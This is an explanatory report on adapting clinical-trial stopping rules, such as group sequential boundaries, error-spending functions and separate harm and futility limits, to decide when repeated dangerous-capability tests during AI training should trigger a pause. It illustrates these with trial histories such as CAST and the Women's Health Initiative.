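# Statistical stopping rules for pausing AI training when a dangerous capability may have been reached

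## Testing a model repeatedly while it is being trained

A statistical stopping rule is a rule, written before the data come in, for deciding when the results so far justify stopping. Statisticians developed such rules mostly for clinical trials, where doctors do not want to keep giving patients the worse of two treatments once the evidence is clear. Companies that build large AI models now face a similar decision when they test a model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, while still training it. The results are noisy, and after each round of tests the company must decide whether to continue training or pause.

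### Runs, checkpoints, thresholds and pauses

A training run is the long computation that turns an untrained network into a working model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Post-training follows, and part of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. At intervals the developer saves a copy of the model as it then stands. This copy is a checkpoint, and testers can examine it at leisure while the run itself moves on. (The word has a second use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes "checkpoints" in the sense of decision points, such as the end of pre-training, at which technical teams must argue to a board that it is safe to proceed.)

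A dangerous capability test is a set of tasks that stand in for some harmful ability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) models such a test as *n* independent trials with *k* successes, and sets a threshold *p*₀ to compare with the model's true success rate *p*. The true rate is how often the model would succeed over endlessly many tasks of the same kind. Testers can't observe it directly because they see only *k* successes in *n* trials.

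The capability threshold is the level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer considers that a model needs stronger safeguards or a pause. The crossing is the moment in training when the model's true ability passes that level, whether or not anyone notices. Published thresholds are described in words rather than as rates. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave this description in announcing that the company's model Astra had met the threshold. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might meet it, and changed its assessment after more tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research that a model would meet if, for example,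 it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five.

A capability threshold described in words has to be turned into a test and a number before any statistical rule can be applied. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. In a clinical trial this would be a serious gap. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, require a clear statement of the primary question and a design with enough power to answer it before anyone applies a method for early looks at the data.

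Some of the danger arises before a model is finished, so testing only the finished model can be too late. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or is forecast to reach it, even if the company never releases the model. The company must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

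A developer may pause by stopping a run that is under way, by letting current runs finish and holding back a larger one, or by halting only the work that lacks certain safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports all three within one summer. In each case the pause lasts until protections are ready, so it is usually reversible, unlike the early end of a trial. Similarly, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, under the first version of its policy Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The kind of pause matters for the statistics because a developer can tolerate false alarms far more often when they delay a few workloads than when they stop its main run.

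### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 pass-or-fail tasks and has set the threshold at a true pass rate of 20%. A model whose true rate is exactly 20% will seldom pass exactly 20 tasks, because its score also depends on which tasks were chosen and on randomness in its output. It will score between 16 and 24 only about three times in four. The developer therefore needs a cut-off some way above 20.

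The claim that a test sets out to challenge is the null hypothesis. Here it is that the model has not crossed the threshold, i.e. that its true rate is at most 20%. Suppose the developer pauses at a score of 28 or more. If the true rate is exactly 20%, luck alone produces such a score in 3.4% of tests, and each of these is a false alarm: a pause although the model has not crossed the threshold. The chance of a false alarm that the developer will accept in a single test is the significance level, by convention often 5%. (A cut-off of 27 would give 5.6%, slightly too much.)

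The opposite error is a missed crossing, a decision to continue training although the model has crossed the threshold. This error becomes less likely the further the model is past the threshold. If the true rate is 30%, the score reaches 28 about 70% of the time. If the true rate is 25%, it does so only 28% of the time, so the test misses nearly three in four crossings of that size. The probability that a test detects a crossing is called its power, and a figure for power means little without the size of the excess the test is meant to detect.

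The chance that a given alarm is false depends on the test's significance level, its power, and how many of the tested models have really crossed the capability threshold. The textbook chapter *Error control* gives the example of 200 studies with a 5% significance level and 80% power, in half of which the null hypothesis is true. They yield 80 true positives and 5 false ones. But if only 10 of 200 tested models had crossed the threshold, the same test would give about 8 correct alarms and 9 or 10 false ones, so more than half of the pauses would be mistakes even though the test worked as designed.

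The developer must also choose the null hypothesis. To support a claim that a capability is absent, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask when testers can rigorously conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. The null hypothesis is then that the rate is at or above the threshold, and the significance level limits missed crossings instead of false alarms. On the 100-task test with a 5% level, the developer could continue training only if the model scored 13 or lower. A score of 20 would justify a pause under this null hypothesis but not under the first one. Much of the dispute over how to trigger a pause is about what to do in the wide range of scores between the two cutoffs.

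### Why repeated looks need a rule

Clinical trials and training runs involve repeated tests and decisions, whereas this report has so far considered only one of each. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) surveyed the investigators of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results while the trial was still going, most often every four or six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Investigators had good reason to look early, because a trial should run no longer than it must to establish a benefit, and should not continue in order to establish a harm. DeMets and Lan trace this principle to the 1967 Greenberg Report.

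Each look at the data (in trials, an interim analysis) adds another chance of a false positive. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe how the British statisticians Peter Armitage and Klim McPherson worked on this problem in articles of 1969 and 1971, and how McPherson then explained it to doctors in a two-page note. The standard calculation assumes that two treatments are equal. Investigators compare them at equal intervals, each time using all the data gathered so far, with a two-sided test at the 5% level (two-sided means that a difference in either direction counts). Pocock puts the chance of at least one false positive at 14% for five looks and 19% for ten. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports a simulation of 10,000 trials with no treatment effect and ten looks each, which also found a false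 positive in 19% of them.

Pocock also analysed a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma as if the investigators had planned five looks. By the fifth look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. This difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test. It was not significant after allowing for five looks, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

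Five looks at 5% might seem to make 25%, and the total is lower because the looks overlap. Write Z\*(j) for the standardised result of the j-th batch of patients alone. With batches of equal size, the test statistic at look k is

Z(k) = [Z\*(1) + … + Z\*(k)] / √k

and the correlation between looks j and k, as *Early Stopping* sets out, is √(j/k). Between the fourth look and the fifth this is √0.8, or about 0.89. The fifth test mostly repeats the fourth, and so adds only a little new risk.

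False alarms are more likely if each look uses fresh, independent data. Each look has a 0.95 chance of giving no false alarm, so the chance of at least one in five looks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The table compares Pocock's figures for accumulating data with the values of 1 − 0.95ᵏ for k independent looks.

| Number of looks, each at the 5% level | All data so far at each look | Fresh data at each look |
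|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.4% |

Both columns keep rising towards 100%. An alarm for a dangerous capability is one-sided because only high scores matter. Using a one-sided test changes the accumulating-data figures slightly and does not change the fresh-data figures.

Repeating the 100-task test raises both the chance of a false alarm and the chance of detecting a model that has crossed the threshold. For a model exactly at the 20% threshold, the chance of a false alarm grows from 3.4% on one test to 16% over five fresh tests and 29% over ten. This is the worst case, because a model well below the threshold will hardly ever reach the alarm score of 28. A model whose true rate stays at 25% has a 72% chance of going undetected on one test, but only about a 20% chance of going undetected on all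 five. A stopping rule is meant to keep most of this benefit while limiting the total chance of a false alarm to a level chosen beforehand.

### One checkpoint or many

Discussions of "sequential testing" for AI models often don't distinguish between how many trials to run on one checkpoint and how to decide across many checkpoints.

The model is frozen within one checkpoint, so each additional task measures the same true rate and makes the estimate more precise. A tester needs about 420 tasks, instead of 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a true rate of 25% exceeds a threshold of 20% at the 5% significance level. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi study how many trials such tests need, and find that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities rest on too few trials to support the policy claims that accompany them. They also derive a procedure that checks the evidence as trials accumulate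 and stops as soon as there is enough. When the model lacks the capability, this saves up to 40% of the trials on average without weakening the guarantee. The clinical methods apply here almost unchanged because all the data concern one fixed model.

The chance of a false alarm during a training run grows with the number of checkpoints tested, even when each test controls its own false-alarm rate. A developer who tested ten checkpoints at the 5% level, with fresh tasks each time, would face a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the model stayed at the threshold throughout. Longer tests would not reduce this chance, because at a fixed 5% level they raise each test's power but leave its false-alarm rate unchanged. Testing for several dangers makes the total grow faster. Three capabilities at five checkpoints require fifteen tests, and if these are independent, the chance of at least one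 false alarm is about 54%. In practice, testers may well reuse the same tasks across checkpoints, which makes the results correlated and probably brings the total somewhat below the figure for fresh tasks.

The main difference from a clinical trial is that a model in training changes between tests. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so investigators can pool their results, and the null hypothesis is either true or false for the whole trial. During training, the null hypothesis can be true in March and false in April. Pooling scores from both months can hide the fact that the model recently crossed the capability threshold, because the March scores describe an earlier version of the model.

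There are six competing approaches to deciding when repeated tests should trigger a pause in training. The one closest to clinical practice fixes a test schedule and a total error rate before the run begins, then divides that error rate among the tests. A related proposal sets separate limits for harm and for futility, the point at which continuing is unlikely to achieve the intended result. Some statisticians would replace the schedule with a running measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when the developer stops. Others reverse the burden of proof, so that training continues only if tests show that the model has not crossed the threshold. Decision theory suggests weighing the harm from a pause against the harm from a missed capability and setting the trigger where the expected loss is smallest. The sixth approach leaves the decision to a board's judgement or to a written safety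 argument of the kind that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) recommends developers produce before they continue any frontier RL run.

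## The case for a fixed schedule of tests and a fixed error budget

A developer that gets a worrying score in the middle of a training run could blame unrepresentative tasks or lenient grading, or expect a lower score on another test next week. Sometimes it will be right. But pausing a large run costs money, so the developer has a reason to search for faults in an alarming score and to accept a reassuring one as it stands. Group sequential design, the standard method for interim analyses in clinical trials, removes most of the developer's freedom to do this. Before the run starts, the developer writes down when it will test, how many tasks it will use, and which score at each test will trigger a pause. Outsiders can then check whether it kept to the rule.

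The method also fixes the error budget, alpha (α), which is the total chance of a false alarm over all looks. A 5% budget covers all the looks together, so repeated testing is not a valid reason to dismiss an alarm.

Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, offered the method as a compromise between trials of a fixed size, which were hard to justify ethically, and trials that re-analysed the data after every patient, which were often impracticable. Pocock proposed dividing the patients into equal groups and testing all the data so far after each group.

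### Working out the boundaries

Suppose a trial has five equal groups. Multiplying the test statistic Z(k) by √k gives the running sum S(k) of the results from each group. If the treatments are equally effective, each group adds an independent draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The task is to find boundaries c₁ to c₅ that give the whole sequence a 5% chance of ever crossing one.

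At the first look this is simple, since the chance that Z(1) lies beyond ±c₁ comes straight from the normal curve. The second look matters only for trials that did not stop at the first. Among those trials, S(1) follows a normal curve with its tails cut off, and the second group adds a fresh normal draw. In general, if f(k) is the density of S(k) among trials still running, then

f(k)(s) = ∫ f(k−1)(u) φ(s − u) du

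where φ is the standard normal density and the integral covers only the values of u at which the trial continued. The area under f(k) beyond the boundary is the chance that the first false positive comes at look k. A computer adjusts the boundaries until these areas add up to 5%.

Many sets of boundaries satisfy this condition. Pocock used the same value at every look. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts high and falls, c(k) = C√(K/k) for K planned looks. This is the same as holding the running sum S(k) to one constant limit. For five looks, C is 2.04. The table gives both sets for a two-sided 5% budget, with the significance level each boundary would have as a single test, as listed in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

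| Look | Pocock boundary | Level of that look | O'Brien–Fleming boundary | Level of that look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 1.58% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.413 | 1.58% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.413 | 1.58% | 2.63 | 0.85% |
| 4 | 2.413 | 1.58% | 2.28 | 2.28% |
| 5 | 2.413 | 1.58% | 2.04 | 4.17% |

Both columns of levels add up to more than 5% because the looks share data. The Haybittle-Peto rule is cruder and needs no integration. As *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes it, the trial stops early only if p is below 0.001, and the last look uses the ordinary 5% level.

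Looking at the data early increases the maximum sample size a trial needs. In an example from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, keeping 90% power under Pocock's rule raises the maximum from 168 patients with one look to 200 with five. O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires a much smaller increase because its last boundary is close to the usual 1.96. When *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* redesigned a myeloma trial with two interim looks, the O'Brien–Fleming version needed 702 patients and the Pocock version 838. However, Pocock's rule stops sooner on average when the effect is real.

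Early stopping also inflates the estimate, since a trial is most likely to stop when chance has exaggerated the effect. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports a simulation with a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations, where estimates from the trials that reached significance averaged 0.53. Unlike the investigators in a trial, a developer can correct this by having testers remeasure the checkpoint that triggered the alarm, using new tasks.

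### A schedule that can change

Both rules require the number of looks to be set in advance. This caused trouble in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. Its monitoring board planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. At the sixth look, the test statistic was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and the board ended the trial almost a year early. DeMets and Lan recount the criticism that followed. The board had scheduled its meetings by calendar date, but the boundaries assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings, and nobody could say what the boundaries would have been if the board had called an extra meeting.

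Lan and DeMets (1983) solved this problem in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*. Investigators choose in advance a spending function, α(t), which sets how much of the error budget they may have used by the time they have collected a fraction t of the planned information. It rises from 0 at the start to α at the end. At each look, they use the same integration as before to find the boundary that uses up exactly the newly available amount. That boundary depends only on past and present looks, so the board can add or move a meeting.

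Lan and DeMets derived their first function from a continuous version of the O'Brien–Fleming rule. If the data arrive without gaps, the running sum behaves like a Brownian motion, a random path with independent normal steps. Consider the chance that such a path reaches a horizontal line at height b by time t. Once a path touches the line, it is equally likely to finish above or below it, so the chance of touching is twice the chance of finishing above. Setting the total at t = 1 equal to α gives

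α₁(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability α/2 (1.96 for a 5% budget).

Pocock's rule has no such continuous version. A path watched without a break will eventually cross any constant boundary on Z, however high, so the chance of a false alarm would be 100%. Lan and DeMets therefore picked a simple function that gives similar boundaries:

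α₂(t) = α ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

The software manual chapter *Spending functions* reports that for four looks the function gives boundaries from 2.368 down to 2.350, close to Pocock's constant of 2.361. The next table shows the share of a one-sided 5% budget that each function has released by each stage. It also includes the even rate αt, which Lan and DeMets considered as well.

| Information fraction t | O'Brien–Fleming type | Pocock type | Even spending |
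|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001% | 1.48% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.19% | 2.62% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 1.14% | 3.54% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2.84% | 4.32% | 4% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A free schedule can be abused, because a board could look more often when the results come near the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that this changes the total error very little with either function, even if the board more than doubles the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend. But if the function is badly chosen, someone who tries hard to exploit the schedule can double the error rate.

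Boards also overrule stopping boundaries, which DeMets and Lan regard as guidelines. They describe a correction for a board that continues after a crossing, which treats the error spent so far as unspent and reallocates it to later looks. This keeps the false alarm rate correct. It would suit a training run poorly, because the overruled alarm may have been true, and a developer that can restart its error budget at will has lost the main benefit of writing the rule down.

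### What counts as information in a training run

The information fraction is the share of the planned evidence collected so far. In a comparison of averages, it is the number of patients so far divided by the target number. In a comparison of survival, it is roughly the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected. Information is the inverse of the variance of the estimate.

When testers add tasks over time on one frozen checkpoint, the fraction is tasks run divided by tasks planned. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied the clinical method this way to existing results for 206 vision-language models (models that accept images as well as text). They added examples in batches of 100 and applied the Pocock spending function after each batch. One of their stopping rules ends a test once the score is confidently above or below a set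 threshold, which is what a capability test needs.

Stopping when the margin of error reached 2.5 points cut the cost by 80% compared with the full benchmark, and stopping when extra examples no longer added much precision cut it by 44%. When two models were more than 2 points apart, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples. It also separated 76% of 1,000 pairs of models, against 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples, but the comparison somewhat favors the sequential test because it could use up to the whole benchmark. Arviv and colleagues mention sorting checkpoints as a possible use, but their data come from finished models rather than a run in progress, and they assume that observations are independent and that the number of looks at the data is fixed in advance. A developer could still use the savings to test more checkpoints for the same money.

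A developer could measure progress across a whole run by the compute used, the tokens processed or the test trials run. Compute and tokens show how far training has gone, but not how much anyone has learned about the model's abilities, because a run can use half its compute without a single test. DeMets and Lan describe a solution to a similar problem in clinical trials whose total information is unknown. The investigators set how much error they may spend by elapsed calendar time, and use the actual information only to calculate the correlation between looks. A developer could likewise spend its error budget according to the share of planned compute used, and calculate the correlations from the test data.

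Compute seems to be the better clock for this purpose. Tokens are a reasonable substitute during pre-training, but in reinforcement learning the compute per token depends heavily on how the model generates and scores its attempts. Either clock fails if the developer extends the run, because the whole error budget has been used by t = 1. The rule should therefore specify beforehand whether an extension counts as a new run with its own budget or draws on a reserve.

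### When every look tests a new model

The boundaries in the first table depend on the overlap between looks. As *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes, group sequential tests typically assume a known correlation between looks, set by the information fractions. If each look tests a new checkpoint with fresh tasks and uses only those results, the correlation is zero. Five looks at Pocock's 1.58% then have a 7.7% chance of a false alarm, and O'Brien and Fleming's five levels give 7.3%. (The cruder Haybittle–Peto rule hardly suffers, at 5.4%, because it spends so little before the last look.)

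The correct levels a(k) follow from multiplying the chances of no false alarm at each look:

(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a_K) = 1 − α

With five equal looks and a 5% budget, each gets 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or 1.02%. A spending function still works, and no integration is needed. The level at each look is the newly released error divided by the chance that no false alarm has happened yet:

a(k) = [α(t_k) − α(t_{k−1})] / [1 − α(t_{k−1})]

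The table applies this to the earlier example, a test of 100 tasks with a threshold at a true pass rate of 20%. Each cell gives the level and the lowest score that triggers a pause.

| Look | Equal levels | O'Brien–Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02%, score 31 | 0.001%, score 39 | 1.48%, score 30 |
| 2 | 1.02%, score 31 | 0.19%, score 33 | 1.16%, score 30 |
| 3 | 1.02%, score 31 | 0.95%, score 31 | 0.95%, score 31 |
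| 4 | 1.02%, score 31 | 1.72%, score 30 | 0.81%, score 31 |
| 5 | 1.02%, score 31 | 2.22%, score 29 | 0.71%, score 31 |

A single test at the 5% level needed a score of 28. If that threshold is raised to 31, the chance that any one look will catch a model with a true rate of 30% falls from 70% to 45%.

Most of the loss comes from testing each group of tasks separately, rather than from the stricter levels. In a trial, the fifth look uses all five groups, whereas here it uses only the newest 100 tasks. If the true rate were 25% throughout, pooling all 500 tasks under an O'Brien–Fleming rule would detect the excess more than 80% of the time. Five separate looks with the scores in the table's third column would detect it only about 42% of the time.

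If testers reuse the same tasks at every checkpoint, this product rule (known as the Šidák correction) still keeps false alarms within budget but is stricter than it needs to be, because the results are correlated. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) describes it as too conservative for highly correlated tests. For monitoring with an unknown number of tests, the paper proposes limiting the chance of a false alarm within a moving window of time. This would suit a model trained with no planned end, although it would not limit the total number of false alarms over the model's life.

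### Pooling checkpoints with a growth curve

Old results become useful again if the developer has a model of how ability grows. The simplest assumption is that some measure of the pass rate, such as its log-odds, rises by the same amount between equally spaced checkpoints. The tester fits a straight line through all the results and uses it to estimate the present ability.

The gain is smaller than in a trial, because the data must determine a slope as well as a level. If K checkpoints have equally precise results, the variance of the fitted value at the latest one is (4K − 2)/(K(K + 1)) times the variance of its own test. For five checkpoints this is 0.6, so five tests of 100 tasks give the same precision as a single test of about 167 tasks on the newest model. Ten such tests give the same precision as a single test of about 290.

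The statistics needed for this already exist. DeMets and Lan review trials that compare rates of change, in which investigators measure each patient several times and test average slopes. The spending function applies directly to these trials if information is defined as the inverse of the variance and each look adds an independent increment. This works because the slope is fixed. A model's ability changes during training, so its correlations across looks have to come from the fitted line instead of the usual formula. A developer could avoid this complication by testing a quantity that stays the same at every look, such as the pass rate that the line predicts for the end of the run. Testing the predicted pass rate would also fit OpenAI's rule on models forecast to reach its Critical level.

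Estimates from a fitted growth curve depend on steady growth, but a developer most needs an alarm when a capability jumps suddenly. Suppose the scores at five checkpoints are 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 30%. A line fitted to them puts the latest model at 22%, just above the 20% threshold, because the four earlier scores lower the estimate. The newest test alone suggests 30%. A sensible rule would reserve part of the error budget for a separate test of the newest checkpoint, so that a jump could be detected even if the growth curve is wrong.

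### Whether to save the error for late looks

Clinical statisticians have mostly had good reasons to save their error budget for the end of a trial. DeMets and Lan explain that the Beta-Blocker trial adopted the O'Brien–Fleming boundary partly because early patients may differ from later ones and early events are few. A trial that stops very early also can't show whether the benefit lasts.

Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026), in *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, reach the opposite conclusion for a different goal, minimising the expected sample size when the effect is real. They simulated thousands of trials and used an optimisation program to find the best boundaries for that goal. With five looks, a maximum of 100 observations and a true effect of half a standard deviation, the best design needed 30.2 observations on average, compared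 with 33.1 for Pocock spending and 45.2 for O'Brien–Fleming spending. With three looks, the best design spent 4.49 percentage points of its 5% error budget at the first look, about twice as much as Pocock spending.

Ham and colleagues also reran a trial of hospital alerts for kidney injury, with eight looks at the data. Over 2,000 random orderings of the patients, the optimal design stopped after 2,491 patients on average, and the O'Brien–Fleming design after 2,666. The comparison somewhat favors the optimal design, because they set the expected effect using the trial's complete results, which aren't available when a trial is being planned.

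This work does not cover checkpoints of a run in progress either, and its main assumption fails there. Early spending helps in its setting because the effect is present at full size from the first observation. A model trained from scratch usually starts far below the threshold, so there is nothing to detect at the early looks and any error allotted to them is wasted. Late spending is therefore the better default when training from scratch. It is a worse choice for reinforcement learning on a model already close to the threshold, because a crossing could come at any look and equal levels are easier to defend.

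Even a late-spending rule should be able to trigger a pause after an extreme early result. Lan and DeMets suggest capping the boundary, for example at 3.5. For five looks with a one-sided 5% budget, this cap lowers the first boundary from 4.23 to 3.50, raises the second only from 2.89 to 2.91, and leaves the rest unchanged.

### One budget for several capabilities

A developer that tests for several dangerous capabilities has to decide whether they share an error budget. If each of three capabilities has its own 5% budget, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A shared budget keeps the total at 5% by dividing it among the capabilities, not necessarily equally. Each capability can still have its own test schedule and spending function.

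*graphMTP* (Le, Yi and He, 2026) presents software for dividing the error budget more flexibly. Each hypothesis starts with its own share of the error. If hypothesis r is rejected, a proportion g(r, j) of its share, fixed beforehand, passes to hypothesis j, whose share grows from α(j) to α(j) + α(r)g(r, j). Say a developer gives 2% to cyberattack skills, 2% to biological weapons and 1% to automated research, with each share to be split equally between the other two after an alarm. If the test for cyberattack skills raises an alarm, the limit rises to 3% for biological weapons and 2% for automated research. The chance of any false alarm stays within 5% however the capabilities depend on each other. Passing on shares matters less here than in a trial, because the first alarm already pauses the run, but it helps if training resumes with safeguards against the first danger while tests for the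 others continue.

In medical trials, simply dividing the error budget between outcomes can waste some of it, because the same patients supply the results for every outcome. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (Danzer, Rufibach and colleagues, 2025) studied cancer trials that measure both survival and the time until the disease progresses. Its method used the correlation between the two to recover about two thirds of the power for survival that a simple split had lost. A developer that uses separate tasks for each capability has little to recover. A model's skills in biology and hacking may well rise together, but false alarms come from luck in the tests, and the luck in one test is independent of the luck in the other.

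Running more tests still makes each one less likely to detect a dangerous capability. Testing three capabilities at five checkpoints takes fifteen tests and allows each a false-alarm probability of only 0.34%, so the alarm score on the 100-task test rises to 32. A model with a true success rate of 30% would reach that score only 37% of the time.

### Whom the error budget protects

Critics can object that a fixed schedule and error budget protect the wrong party. They limit the probability of a false alarm, which costs the developer money, but not that of a missed crossing, which may do the public far more harm. The objection has force, because a rule can stay within its error budget and still be nearly useless. Suppose the threshold is a 20% pass rate and the budget is 5% over five looks. A developer could stay within that budget by testing ten tasks at each checkpoint and pausing if the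 model passes at least six. A model with a true pass rate of 30% would then trigger the alarm at a given look less than 5% of the time.

Mathematically, the limit could apply to missed detections instead of false alarms. *E-valuator* (2025), which applies sequential tests to the step-by-step work of AI agents, controls the false alarm rate but notes this alternative and leaves the choice to the user. Limiting missed detections in training runs would mean reversing the null hypothesis.

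Defenders of the error budget can answer much of the objection without going that far. The 5% figure is a convention from drug trials, where a false positive can put a useless drug on the market. A pause in training is usually reversible, so a developer could accept a budget of 20%. Each of five looks would then be allowed a 4.4% chance of a false alarm, and the alarm score on the 100-task test would return to 28, its value before any correction.

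A proper design also fixes the test's power by specifying how large an excess the test must be able to detect and including enough tasks to detect it. If the 5% budget is split equally across five looks, each checkpoint needs about 670 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 25% at any one look, compared with 420 for a single test. If a developer states the error budget but not the power, the public knows how often training would be paused needlessly but not how likely the test is to detect a real excess.

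## The case for separate limits for harm and for futility

A symmetric boundary requires evidence as strong to stop a drug trial for harm as to stop it for benefit. Many trial statisticians think this is wrong. They set one boundary for benefit, another for harm that requires less evidence, and often a third for futility, meaning that the trial has little chance of reaching its aim. *Futility, Efficacy, and Safety*, an undated text on trial design, treats these as separate decisions with separate standards of evidence.

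In a training run, a score high enough to suggest that the model has crossed the danger threshold corresponds to harm in a clinical trial, and evidence that the model is still below the threshold corresponds to benefit. Anyone who accepts the clinical argument should therefore pause a run on weaker evidence than they would need to declare the model safe.

### Why harm needs less proof

Doctors' duty to trial participants outranks the research. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* cites the Declaration of Helsinki, which requires doctors to stop a study immediately once the risks outweigh the potential benefits. Apparent benefit creates no such clear duty, because a trial stopped early on a promising result may not change how doctors treat other patients. *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, the protocol for a trial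 of low-dose aspirin, accordingly requires less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

The argument for a harm boundary that is easier to cross is weaker when a finding of harm also has to persuade people. If doctors already prescribe a drug widely, a trial that stops on thin evidence of harm may not convince them to change. A developer that pauses its own training run has far fewer people to convince, and it can resume later. The argument therefore seems stronger in AI training than in medicine.

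### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, assuming this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared three of these drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, with a placebo. Its investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients, enough for 90% power to detect a 30% fall in sudden deaths. They were confident enough to propose a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looked only for benefit.

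DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the monitoring board changed this before enrolment began. The board tightened the level for benefit to 2.5% and recommended a 2.5% boundary for harm, which it called advisory. According to the University of Washington lectures *Interim Monitoring* (2023), the spending function released half of each 2.5% evenly as deaths and cardiac arrests accumulated, and the other half only at the end.

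In September 1988 the board saw results for the two groups, having chosen not to know which was taking the drugs. One group had 3 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests among 576 patients, and the other had 19 among 571. The test statistic was −3.43, beyond the harm boundary of −3.22 that the spending function would have set. The board decided that 22 events, out of an expected 425, were too few to act on. By April 1989 there were 48 events, 35 of them in patients taking the drugs, and the board had lowered the expected total to 300. The statistic was now −3.22, past the boundary of −2.97, and the board dropped encainide and flecainide from the trial.

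The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) compares 730 patients taking those two drugs with 725 on placebo. In the drug group, 33 patients had died from arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 in the placebo group. Deaths from all causes numbered 56 in the drug group and 22 in the placebo group.

The board could act on a formal boundary in April 1989 only because the spending function released error budget early. An O'Brien–Fleming type of function with the same 2.5% budget would have put the boundary at about −5.5. Saving the budget for late looks makes sense only if an early crossing is implausible, but CAST's investigators thought any harm was implausible. A harm boundary should probably release part of its budget evenly from the start.

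When the board continued the trial with moricizine alone, it allowed a 5% error rate for harm and 2.5% for benefit. It ended this second trial in July 1991, after 15 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo in the first two weeks of treatment.

### The Women's Health Initiative

The Women's Health Initiative tested whether estrogen plus progestin would prevent heart disease in 16,608 mostly healthy women past menopause. The main feared side effect was breast cancer. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how statisticians showed hypothetical results to the monitoring board, asked whether its members would stop the trial, and then wrote stopping boundaries to match the answers.

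The plan had 15 half-yearly looks with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, at a one-sided significance level of 2.5% for benefit and 5% for harm. Anderson and colleagues justify the difference by the need to protect ostensibly healthy volunteers. The plan tested breast cancer at the full 5% level and divided another 5% among seven other outcomes, which therefore needed stronger evidence of harm to cross their boundaries.

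Hormones might prevent one disease and cause another, so the plan also included a global index. It was based on the time to each woman's first event among heart disease, breast cancer, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, endometrial cancer, colorectal cancer, hip fracture and death from another cause. The board would consider stopping for harm only if an outcome crossed its own boundary and the index was below −1.0. The table gives the main results at the tenth look.

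| Outcome | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (benefit) | above 2.68 | −1.23 |
| Breast cancer (harm) | below −2.32 | −3.19 |
| Stroke (harm) | below −3.25 | −2.33 |
| Blood clot in the lung (harm) | below −3.25 | −2.17 |
| Global index (harm) | below −1.00 | −1.62 |

On 31 May 2002 the board recommended ending the trial, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported a 26% higher rate of breast cancer among women taking the hormones. The rate of first events in the global index was 15% higher (95% confidence interval 3% to 28%), or 19 extra events per 10,000 women per year.

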